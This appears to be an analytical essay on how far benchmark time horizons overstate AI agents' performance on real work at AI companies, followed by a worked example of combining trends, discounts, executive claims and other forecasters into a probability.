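The tasks are jobs that people in OpenAI's research organisation gave to agents. Some of these people build infrastructure or manage projects, so "research task" includes a lot of support work. When OpenAI published its first figures in September, it said that an AI classifier judges whether the agent succeeded, and that it sorts tasks by the estimated time a person would take. It leaves out tasks with an uncertain outcome and any chart point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. OpenAI revised the method for the November report.

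This sampling method probably makes the agents look more capable than they are. Staff tend to hand over work they think an agent can do, and they hardly use agents for high-level planning. Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably removes some of the vaguest tasks. The results also depend on whether tasks completed with human help count as successes, because more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the September data involved at least one human intervention.

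Success also depends on the kind of work. The table adds figures from two news articles about the November report, the Russian *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

| Kind of work at OpenAI | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
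| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication (broad category) | 69% |
| Analysis (broad category) | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure (broad category) | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs models for users | 25% |

Task length may explain some of these differences, since checking on a training run probably takes less time than writing code to run models. The higher rates may also be overstated. TechRadar notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct, and a classifier could miss those mistakes.

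Google DeepMind published a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model, covering only one period. According to Decrypt, the company also said that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. A person may contribute very little to a change that an agent has almost finished, so this figure is not a failure rate.

### Ramez Naam's argument

In November 2026, Naam converted the two companies' charts into time horizons. He found that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. His OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for unclear or unsolvable tasks and for faults in the agents' tools.

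He compared these figures with benchmark-based estimates, using the rule of thumb that converts Epoch Capabilities Index scores into time horizons. The estimates were about nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times longer than the real figure, and about six hours for Google, 41 times longer. The original AI 2027 trajectory was more than 100 times too long. Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% time horizon rose far more slowly from June to October than either METR's trend or AI 2027 would predict.

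Hanania's *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* uses Naam's chart to argue against a critic who had extrapolated several benchmarks and concluded that timelines were very short.

A 33-fold gap in task length corresponds to a much smaller gap in success rates, because success falls slowly as tasks get longer. If a model had an 80% time horizon of nine hours and its success rate fell as slowly as Claude Opus 4.6's, it would complete about 89% of three-hour tasks and 84% of six-hour ones. OpenAI's agents completed 46% and 35% of tasks of roughly those lengths, about half the success rate the benchmarks imply.

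### Is the gap growing?

OpenAI's success rates allow a rough check. METR's curve has two unknowns, the 50% time horizon and the steepness, so success rates at two task lengths determine it. The table treats the two groups of tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the geometric mean of each range's endpoints.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% | Odds × 2.9 |
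| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% | Odds × 3.6 |
| Implied 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min | × 2.6 |
| Implied 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | × 1.3 |

The 80% time horizon hardly moved, which is consistent with Naam's view. But the 50% time horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than the 4.3 months METR measured on its own tasks. On the longer tasks, agents improved faster than the benchmark trend implies. If the time horizon had doubled every 4.3 months, with a success curve like that of Opus 4.6, the odds of success would only have doubled in these seven months. Whether the gap is growing depends on how much reliability the forecaster requires.

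The implied 80% figures are very sensitive to small changes in the rates because they lie far outside the two-to-eight-hour range. If the October rate for the shorter tasks had been 44% instead of 46%, the 80% time horizon would have been 9 minutes, while the 50% one would still have been 1 hour 49 minutes. OpenAI charts other task lengths too, so Naam's estimate should be less sensitive than this one. The match at 16 minutes is partly a coincidence, since his figure includes an upward adjustment and the table's does not.

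Impossible tasks are one reason an 80% time horizon might stall. If a tenth of the tasks can't be done as asked, an agent has to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. Leaving out the impossible tasks would raise the implied time horizon for October from 16 minutes to 26, or to 44 if a fifth of the tasks were impossible. Even 44 minutes is a small fraction of nine hours, which supports Naam's view that such corrections don't change his conclusion about the size of the gap.

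A changing mix of tasks is harder to correct for. OpenAI warns that staff may have given agents different work as the models improved. Suppose agents succeed at 79% of monitoring jobs and 25% of jobs that involve writing code to run models. If staff assign equal numbers of each, the average success rate is 52%. If they then assign three coding jobs for every monitoring job, the average falls to 38.5%, although the agents are as good as before. OpenAI says its researchers increasingly delegate longer and higher-level tasks, so its figures may understate the improvement. But they also use agents more for monitoring and technical help, where success rates are high, which would raise the average even if the agents hadn't improved.

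### Whose hours?

METR counts the hours a skilled newcomer would need, whereas a company's estimate may assume someone who already knows the code. If a job takes an insider one hour and a newcomer ten, the same agent's time horizon will be ten times longer on METR's scale. Naam says people had expected this difference to create a gap of up to tenfold. Dividing his ratios by ten leaves a gap of three to four times. If newcomers take only three times as long, the remaining gap is 11 to 14 times.

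Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, published months before Naam's article, gives a lower estimate. It estimates that time horizons are only two or three times shorter on randomly selected tasks inside AI companies than on METR's suite, and reports no sign that the gap is growing quickly. This was an informed guess about early-2026 models, made without OpenAI's data. It is consistent with Naam's figures only if insiders are about ten times as fast as newcomers.

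The human times in METR's suite are also uncertain, and *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the time horizons to account for this. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would move every time horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3. That error alone could put Naam's figure of 33 anywhere from 14 to 76. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the time horizons by 28 to 47%, which would widen the gap. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but the analysis could not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to stronger people.

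Naam's benchmark figures are also extrapolations. The longest 80% time horizon METR had published by May was 3 hours 6 minutes, for a preview of Claude Mythos. OpenAI's 16 minutes is about 12 times shorter, and Google's 9 minutes is about 21 times shorter. These ratios are probably too low, because October's models were better than May's, but they don't depend on a rule of thumb.

### What programmers gained

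METR measured the effect of AI on real programming in a randomised trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed. Afterwards they believed the tools had made them about 20% faster, which supports the doubts about Anthropic's staff surveys.

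By that time, the best systems could already solve about 60% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The developers had advantages that the benchmark doesn't measure. They knew their own code and its unwritten standards, and could often fix a bug faster than they could explain it to a model and check its answer.

The result did not last. In METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the winter of 2025–26, newer data suggest that more recent tools speed developers up materially. But METR now considers its method unreliable, because some developers refused to take part, or withheld certain tasks, when they expected AI to make the work faster. For example, if AI halves the time for half of all tasks and makes no difference to the rest, the average saving is 25%. If developers withhold half of the tasks that AI speeds up, the study will find a saving of only 17%.

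Many developers now run several agents at once. Someone who sets three agents to work on three tasks that take two hours each may finish them all in two hours, but a study that times each task separately will show no gain. METR is therefore looking at other measures, including automatic analysis of the agents' session records.

METR also tested whether code that passes a benchmark's tests is good enough to use. It asked maintainers, who decide what goes into an open-source project, to review AI-written changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench. The maintainers would have rejected about half. Automatic tests check what a program does, but maintainers also have to consider whether other people can read and extend the code.

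If half of the passing solutions are unacceptable, a score of 80% means about 40% of the changes are ready to merge. On the Opus 4.6 curve, success falls from 80% to 40% when a task becomes 20 times longer, so stricter standards alone could explain much of Naam's gap. METR published the result in March 2026, and newer agents may write cleaner code. A rejected change can also be useful, because an agent can often revise it using the reviewer's comments.

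### Research without an answer key

Research is further from the benchmarks than programming, because nobody has the answer in advance. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and colleagues tested agents on research using what they call shadow evaluations. They gave leading agents the main research questions of two unpublished AI papers, thousands of dollars for computing, and six days to write their own paper. The answers weren't online, so the agents could not have memorised them. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results.

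They rejected both. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but soon dropped them on the basis of poor or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course. When AI reviewers pointed out many of the weaknesses that the human reviewers later found, the agents added caveats instead of trying something else. Both agents stopped with hours left and more than half of their budget for model use unspent, despite instructions to spend it.

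Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew they were reading an AI's work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the problem. Kapoor and Narayanan are well-known sceptics of explosive AI progress. They recruited some colleagues who disagree with them, and the team could not agree on whether the agents lacked creativity or had committed to an idea too early. A reader commented that the software around the model, which manages its plans, budget and notes, may have caused some of the failures. If so, better software could improve the results without a better model.

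METR found a similar weakness in a project with a clear score. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that people now need about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, to gain each further 1% of speed. METR then let six AI models try, with up to $10,000 per run, and The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, gained about 1% and 1.5%.

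METR used these runs to calculate an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper only below that budget. The horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, while the whole project involved about $250,000 of human effort. The speedrun's maintainer judged about 70% of the agents' ideas usable, but most of them only adjusted settings. Several newer models had come out by the time the results appeared. METR also did not test people and agents working together, which is how most researchers use AI.

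How companies train models helps explain these results. According to Newsroom America, reinforcement learning works well in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but is hard to apply to choosing a research direction, which may take months to prove right or wrong.

### Months of work with a test to check it

On well-suited projects, agents have done far more work than one would expect from their time horizons. An analyst at Redwood Research gave them two software projects that he thought would take one person 3 to 30 years. He spent an hour or two writing instructions and gave the agents some reminders along the way. He judged that they completed 3 to 12 months' worth of useful work on each project. One of the programs nearly beat a commercial product in some respects, but it had bugs, missing features and low-quality code.

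The agents managed this because they could check their own progress. An agent writes a set of tests, changes the program, runs the tests and repeats, so one bad decision need not ruin the project. The analyst estimated that the 50% time horizon for such work was about 20 times longer than on METR's suite. He had expected it to be four times longer. His estimate applies to software that is easy to test and needs few new ideas. Even for that software, he thought the 90% time horizon was much shorter.

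He also gave the agents a research task, improving something experts had already optimised. They made between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of progress. They spent most of their effort on small adjustments and were poor at deciding which ideas to pursue, much as in the NanoGPT speedrun. So a reliable score doesn't by itself make work easy for agents if further progress depends on new ideas.

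This distinction fits some of OpenAI's figures. The analyst had doubted that environments for training models would be easy to check, and OpenAI's agents succeed at only 29% of the work on them. He also points out that checking some optimisations to the code for running models takes expensive full-scale experiments, even though such code may look easy to test.

AI companies' revenue in 2025 was almost double what forecasters had expected, which is further evidence that the gains are real. An agent doesn't have to be reliable to be worth paying for. Suppose a three-hour task takes half an hour to explain and check, and the agent succeeds 46% of the time. Handing it over saves 0.46 × 180 − 30 = 53 minutes on average. A ten-minute task with an 80% success rate and five minutes of explaining and checking saves only three minutes. Much of an agent's value can therefore come from tasks well beyond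 its 80% time horizon, as long as people can recognise a failure quickly.

OpenAI's researchers act as if agents help them. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices. When the company asked 101 of them what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's staff or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. These answers are hypothetical and come from people whose employer sells the product, but researchers would be unlikely to give them about a tool that didn't work.

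Heavy use of AI agents doesn't necessarily make progress much faster. *AI as Normal Technology* refers to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the part of a job that isn't sped up limits the overall gain. If agents do half of the work a hundred times faster and the other half takes as long as before, the whole job takes 0.5 + 0.5/100 = 0.505 of the original time, so it is not quite twice as fast. At OpenAI, the agents' working time per researcher has grown elevenfold, to 5.7 eight-hour days for each calendar day. Yet the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch AI has measured since late 2024. As *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* notes, OpenAI's models score better on the company's own version, so even this small difference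 may not be real.

### How large a discount?

The estimates cover a wide range, depending on the work.

| Kind of work | Time horizon compared with METR's suite | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Large software projects that are cheap to test and need few new ideas | About 20 times longer | Redwood Research, 50% success |
| Tasks inside AI companies | 2–3 times shorter | Redwood Research, before OpenAI's data |
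| Tasks inside AI companies | 33–41 times shorter | Naam, 80% success |
| Open-ended research | No estimate | AI as Normal Technology, two rejected papers |

Benchmark scores predict performance well on work that resembles the benchmark, meaning self-contained tasks that a program can check and that don't require a new idea. On large projects of this kind, AI has done even better than the scores suggested, at least if a 50% success rate and untidy code are acceptable.

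For the everyday work of an AI company, OpenAI's figures and METR's review of SWE-bench solutions both support cutting the predicted success rate by about half, although they come from different tasks and different judges. For task length, a tenfold discount is a reasonable middle value between Redwood Research's estimate and Naam's, but the true discount could easily be threefold or fortyfold. The case for also discounting the growth rate is weaker, because OpenAI's agents have improved at close to the benchmark pace at 50% success. Only forecasts that require high reliability should assume much slower progress.

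No numerical discount is justified for open-ended research, because two rejected papers are not enough to show how quickly agents are improving at it. Outside AI companies, nobody has published comparable success rates. In many workplaces, as Lee points out, goals can change and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good, so the discount there is probably larger than half.

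## How should a forecaster combine present measurements, trends and claims?

Sarma and colleagues recommend combining several imperfect signals instead of relying on one definitive measure. A sensible order is to start from present measurements, extend them along the trend, and only then adjust for people's claims. The example below follows one forecast through these steps, using invented numbers.

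### The question and the starting point

On 1 January, a forecaster wants to know whether AI will be able to do a day's work for a software company by the end of the year. To make the question resolvable, she asks whether a named testing group will publish, by 31 December, a result in which an AI system on public sale completes at least half of a fixed set of 100 software jobs without help. Each job took the company's staff about eight hours. If the group publishes no results for any system, the question is void. Whether the group publishes should depend little on how fast AI improves, so voiding the question is unlikely to distort her forecasting record.

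The best public model came out on 1 December and has a 50% time horizon of 10 hours on a benchmark. The forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that the true figure is between 5 and 20 hours, which is one doubling either way. Counting in doublings is convenient because errors in time horizons are multiplicative.

Next she works out how many months of progress can count. There are 13 months between the model's release and the deadline, but the group needs about three months to test a model and publish the result. Record-setting models appear about every two months, so the last one to qualify will be a month old on average. That leaves nine months of progress. She also needs evidence for the delays, because forecasters can overestimate them, as some did on Cybench when they expected companies to hold back their scores.

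### Trends and the discount for real work

The jobs are real work, so she divides the 10 hours by ten, which is the middle of the range of discounts suggested by data from AI companies. This gives a central estimate of one hour for today's time horizon on such jobs. The horizon has to reach eight hours, which takes three doublings.

She has three sources of error. The benchmark figure could be off by one doubling either way, the discount by a factor of three (1.6 doublings), and progress over nine months by a factor of 1.7 (0.75 doublings), even if she knows the trend. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

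√(1² + 1.6² + 0.75²) ≈ 2.0 doublings

With a bell curve of that width around each trend, she gets these chances:

| Doubling time | Weight | Doublings in nine months | Chance of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 30% | 1.3 | 14% |
| 4 months | 50% | 2.25 | 32% |
| 3 months | 20% | 3 | 50% |

The weighted average is 30%. The forecaster can set the weights by starting with equal ones, multiplying each by the probability of the last few results under that trend, and rescaling them to total 100%. The weights then depend on the record rather than on which trend she finds most plausible.

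The discount is the largest source of error. If someone tested today's best model on the jobs themselves and got exactly the one hour she assumed, the combined error would shrink to 1.25 doublings. Her answer would fall from 30% to 22%, because part of the 30% comes from the chance that AI is already much better at this work than she thinks.

### What a company's claim adds

A chief executive now tells an interviewer that his company's models will do most day-long software jobs by the end of the year. The forecaster needs to estimate how likely he would be to say this if it were going to happen, and how likely if it were not. Bayes' rule then gives:

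new odds = old odds × (chance of the claim if "yes" / chance of the claim if "no")

Suppose he would make the claim 80% of the time if the event were coming and 50% of the time if it were not. Her odds were 0.30/0.70 = 0.43. Multiplying by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 gives 0.69, which is a probability of 41%. The answer depends heavily on the second of his two percentages:

| What she observes | Chance of this if "yes" | Chance of this if "no" | New probability |
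|---|---|---|---|
| A claim from someone who often makes such claims | 80% | 50% | 41% |
| A claim he would make regardless | 80% | 80% | 30% |
| A claim he would rarely make without inside information | 80% | 10% | 77% |
| No claim from the executive in the first row | 20% | 50% | 15% |

A claim can raise the forecast only if its absence would have lowered it. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) applies this reasoning to company researchers who expect AI to automate AI research soon. If nobody at the companies expected this by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt that it would happen by then. Some do expect it, which is therefore evidence that it will, though "far from conclusive", since many other researchers expect it later.

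Two mistakes would give the claim too much weight. One is to multiply by 1.6 three times, which gives 64%, because three executives of the same company say the same thing, when they have probably all seen the same internal results. The other is to adjust the forecast when the chief executive is only describing a published score, which the forecaster has already used in her starting point.

The percentages are the hardest part, because nobody has a long record of one executive's claims on similar questions. Todd's rule, that what company leaders promise in six months takes six to eighteen, offers a rough check. Under this rule, something promised in twelve months takes twelve to thirty-six, so this event would arrive after the deadline, which is a reason to prefer 41% to 77%.

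### Other forecasters and a wider interval

Averaging a crowd's forecast with a less accurate one can improve on the crowd's forecast alone when the two make different mistakes. The AI system in *AIA Forecaster* (2025) was less accurate than the consensus of prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, but the average of the two was more accurate than the consensus.

Suppose a panel's median forecast on the same question is 25%. The forecaster first checks whether the panel read the same rules and had heard the chief executive's claim. If so, she can average the two forecasts by taking the square root of the product of their odds. Her odds are 0.69 and the panel's are 0.33, so the combined odds are √(0.69 × 0.33) = 0.48, which is a probability of 32%.

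Last, she allows for errors that her method leaves out. The 2025 survey gives an idea of how large they can be. Respondents' 80% intervals for AI companies' revenue contained the outcome only 58% of the time. On a bell curve, those intervals would have to be about 1.6 times as wide to reach 80%. Their benchmark intervals needed no widening. She widens her own error by a factor of 1.3, from 2.0 doublings to 2.6, and repeats the calculation. The trend-based probability becomes 34%, the claim raises it to 45%, and the panel brings it back to 34%.

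Widening changes her numerical forecast much more. On the trends alone, her median for the time horizon on these jobs is a little over four hours. Her 80% interval was 1 to 19 hours before widening and is now about 40 minutes to 28 hours. The lower end is below her estimate of today's level because she is unsure of that estimate too.

Lifland made a similar allowance in 2025. The AI 2027 team's model gave a median of December 2028 for superhuman coding, but he moved his own median to 2030 to allow for flaws he had not thought of. By August 2026 he thought 2030 looked more accurate. Unlike the forecaster in the example, he moved his median as well as widening his forecast. Moving the median later makes sense only if the unknown problems mostly cause delay.

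### Which evidence deserves the most weight?

Critics such as Naam and Witkin would choose different weights, because they want forecasts to stay close to what AI demonstrably does in use. Their best argument is that test results have repeatedly failed to carry over to real use. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog points out that Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon falls from about 50 minutes to about 8 when project maintainers, rather than automatic tests, judge its code. Caution also works well in most fields. Metaculus found that two thirds of the yes-or-no questions in its spring 2026 tournament resolved "no".

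The weakness of this approach is that evidence from use arrives late. METR's careful trial showing that AI slowed programmers down was out of date within a year. The commenter therefore gave weight both to the eight minutes and to signs in METR's newer data that developers were gaining more from AI than before.

People who rely on trends reply that today's failures are a poor guide to next year's abilities. The forecaster who writes the newsletter Telling the Future (2026) wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, and he suspected that they were the wrong tool. In August 2026 he judged that they had come close. Todd argued in March 2025 that four drivers of progress would all keep working through 2028: larger training runs, reinforcement learning, more computing per answer and better software for agents. So far they have. The numbers he gave for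 a continued trend were still too low, which shows that a forecaster who expects progress to continue still has to work out which trend to extend.

The AI Futures Project puts more weight on mechanisms, above all on AI speeding up AI research. A forecaster with a theory of what drives a trend might anticipate a change in those drivers, which isn't possible from the trend line alone. The forecaster can also use the theory to identify which results matter. In a pilot survey, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters about a threefold acceleration before 2029, defined as a two-year period with as much growth in "effective compute" as the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute counts better algorithms as extra computing power.

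The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When the participants imagined that AI already outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the medians were 20.5% and 18%, so most of the disagreement disappeared. Many participants already expected AI to beat people on RE-Bench's day-long tasks, so that result would have given them little new information. The groups were very small, and some participants seem to have understood the definition differently.

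However, forecasts based on mechanisms have a poor record of predicting numbers. The AI Futures Project's model includes the feedback from AI to research, yet it assigned almost no probability to the speed-up at Anthropic.

Trends deserve most of the weight in forecasts of test scores up to a year ahead, because even steadily shrinking doubling times hardly change the result over that period. In forecasts of real work, evidence from use matters at least as much as trends, as the size of the discount error in the example shows. Mechanisms become important two or three years ahead, when small differences in acceleration lead to very large differences in the forecast.

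### How far should one result move a forecast?

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has published revisions to his forecasts with his reasons. At the start of 2025, he gave a 25% chance that AI could fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029. He lowered this to about 15% in August 2025, after the release of GPT-5, and raised it to about 26% in early 2026.

He explains the first in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). He had thought it plausible that AI would reach a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5's was a little over two hours. The time horizon had doubled every 135 days in 2025, compared with about 210 days over the longer run. But the faster pace could have come from a single jump when o3 was released, so he expected the time horizon to double every 170 days from then on.

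A reader asked whether Greenblatt was overreacting to one model when he cut his probability of automation by 2029 from 25% to 15%. OpenAI might, for example, have wanted GPT-5 to be cheap to run rather than as capable as possible. Whether the cut was too large depends on how much of the 25% came from the possibility of a very fast 2025. If Greenblatt had given such a year a one-in-three chance, with a 50% chance of automation by 2029 if it happened and 12.5% if it didn't, his overall probability would have been 25%. Once the fast year failed to happen, the right probability would have been 12.5%, and his cut would have been slightly too small.

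His reasons for the second revision appear in a later post by Redwood Research. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 were both well above his expectations, but he did not update much because some models are bound to be large jumps. Then Opus 4.6 exceeded his expectations again. He had also seen agents complete software projects that would take people months.

If a surprise is 1.5 times as likely in a world where automation comes by 2029 as in one where it doesn't, one surprise raises the probability of automation by 2029 from 15% to 21%, and three independent surprises raise it to 37%. But successive models often share the same training advances, and then three surprises raise the probability by less.

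METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 could not have justified the change by itself. Extending GPT-5's time horizon on METR's newer tasks at Greenblatt's 170-day doubling time gives about seven and a half hours by February 2026, which is within METR's interval for Opus 4.6. The large projects were better evidence because he had not expected AI to manage them yet.

Forecasters can use a rough mathematical check for overreaction. If a forecaster's probabilities are well calibrated, nobody can predict the direction of her next revision. The squared changes in her probability p therefore add up, on average, to the fall in p × (1 − p), which measures her uncertainty. For a forecast that starts at 25%, the expected total by the time the question is resolved is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.19. The squares of Greenblatt's two revisions add up to 0.10² + 0.11² = 0.02, about an eighth of that, in more than a quarter of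 the available time. So he has not moved unusually much, but he was no more certain at the end than at the beginning. A forecaster who kept revising without becoming more certain on many questions would be overreacting, but a single question can't show this. Greenblatt describes his guesses as unstable.

The AI Futures Project also lengthened its timelines in 2025 and shortened them in spring 2026. Its milestone is an automated coder, meaning AI good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. According to the project, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

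These are large changes for three months, but a modest change in the estimated rate of progress can move a forecast date a lot. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Going from an 80% time horizon of one hour to one of 2,000 hours, a working year, takes 11 doublings. That takes 60 months at the slower pace and 44 at the faster one, a difference of 16 months.

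Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 impressed him. At four months per doubling, that moves his forecast another six months earlier. Opus 4.6 was also among the new data behind the faster doubling time, so it affected his forecast twice. That is legitimate if he learned two separate things from it, one about the pace of progress and one about what the work requires. But he lowered the requirement because of an impression, so that change is more likely to be an overreaction.

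A forecaster can guard against this by writing down in advance which results would change her mind, and by how much. Sarma and colleagues suggest triggers such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, or automating more than half of AI research. Triggers have to be precise. People could argue about whether the first has already happened, because the agents in Greenblatt's experiments needed occasional reminders.

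### When forecasts agree

Surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for general AI. Sarma and colleagues think this agreement strengthens the evidence, but warn that all the methods share serious limitations. The methods also share inputs, since survey respondents have seen METR's chart and modellers fit their curves to it.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project forecast the arrival of an automated coder by extrapolating three trends: time horizons, revenue, and how much AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave almost the same date. But each calculation used the same model of how computing power and research grow, and the same people chose the parameters. They admitted that they might have leaned towards their existing views without noticing. If the errors of three methods have a correlation of 0.8, the methods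 are worth about 1.15 independent ones, by the formula for effective sample size (3/2.6).

When one forecast copies another, their agreement can add no information. ForecastBench, the continuing test of AI systems as forecasters, shows participants the current price on a prediction market or a similar crowd forecast for half of its questions. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that a participant who only submitted that price would score 70.9 on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50. ForecastBench's baseline models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it. Nearly all of their apparent skill came from the market, so their agreement with it is not an independent second opinion.

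A forecaster should write down her own estimate before looking at anyone else's, then ask what the others based theirs on. Sources matter more than the number of panels that agree with her, so one panel that disagrees because it has talked to AI researchers is more useful than five that agree because they read the same chart she did.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI forecasting systems can now supply one of those other opinions for a few dollars. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The Cassi system splits a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines several models' forecasts. It ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which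 often concern one-off events and need more judgement than extending a data series does.

The human baseline in this comparison is weak. The superforecasters made their forecasts once, in July 2024, and the institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with AI systems that later answered different questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to measuring AI systems against this single past round. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute lists the same problem among its own caveats and planned a new human round for the autumn.

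Dominus also compared 527 ForecastBench entries with the market prices they had been shown. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests. The Cassi system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market.

Metaculus makes a fairer comparison, because its professional forecasters and the bots answer the same new questions. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of ten professionals beat the ten best bots by 20 points per question, which on Metaculus's scale means the professionals gave the actual outcome about 22% more probability on average. The lead shrank to 1.25 points in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a summer lead of 0.26 points, which is far too small to distinguish from luck. Individual professionals still took the top four places.

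Bots have also entered the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on about fifty questions. One came third in the spring Cup. In July, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported that Metaculus users gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer Cup. A bot won on 5 September, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The winning bot's developer had spent less than 150 hours on it. Luck can strongly affect rankings based on only fifty questions, and Telling the Future, whose author works with one of the competing companies, compares such results to exhibition matches.

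Metaculus's main results don't show how well bots predict what AI will be able to do, because they combine questions about AI with questions on 16 other subjects. The AI questions that Metaculus gives as examples from its spring tournament are about company news, such as whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing.

The little direct evidence of forecasters' accuracy is discouraging. In November 2026, Astral Codex Ten reported that the best human and AI forecasters had estimated that summer only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem during the year. OpenAI released its solution to one in September. Some experts don't think AI is especially hard to forecast, because 5% events sometimes happen and forecasters' misses on AI may all share one cause. Others suspect that the usual method of making small adjustments to a historical base rate fails for AI.

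Metaculus tells its own bots, in their instructions, that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. Changing the instructions may not be enough for good AI forecasts. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that a system asked to assume fast progress just raises all its AI estimates without working out what would follow.

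*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) has begun to test AI forecasting more directly by recording leading models' forecasts of benchmark scores for 2026 and 2027. All the models forecast further gains, but the predicted sizes varied widely, most of all for Humanity's Last Exam with tool use. Their agreement on the direction is weak evidence that scores will rise, because they were trained on much the same text.

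Until such forecasts resolve, an AI system is more useful for research than for setting the final probability. It can look for measurements the forecaster has missed, check the resolution rules and calculate how far off each trend has been in the past. If she also wants its probability, she should give it the current record and the trends but not her own number, and treat its answer as one more forecast in the panel.
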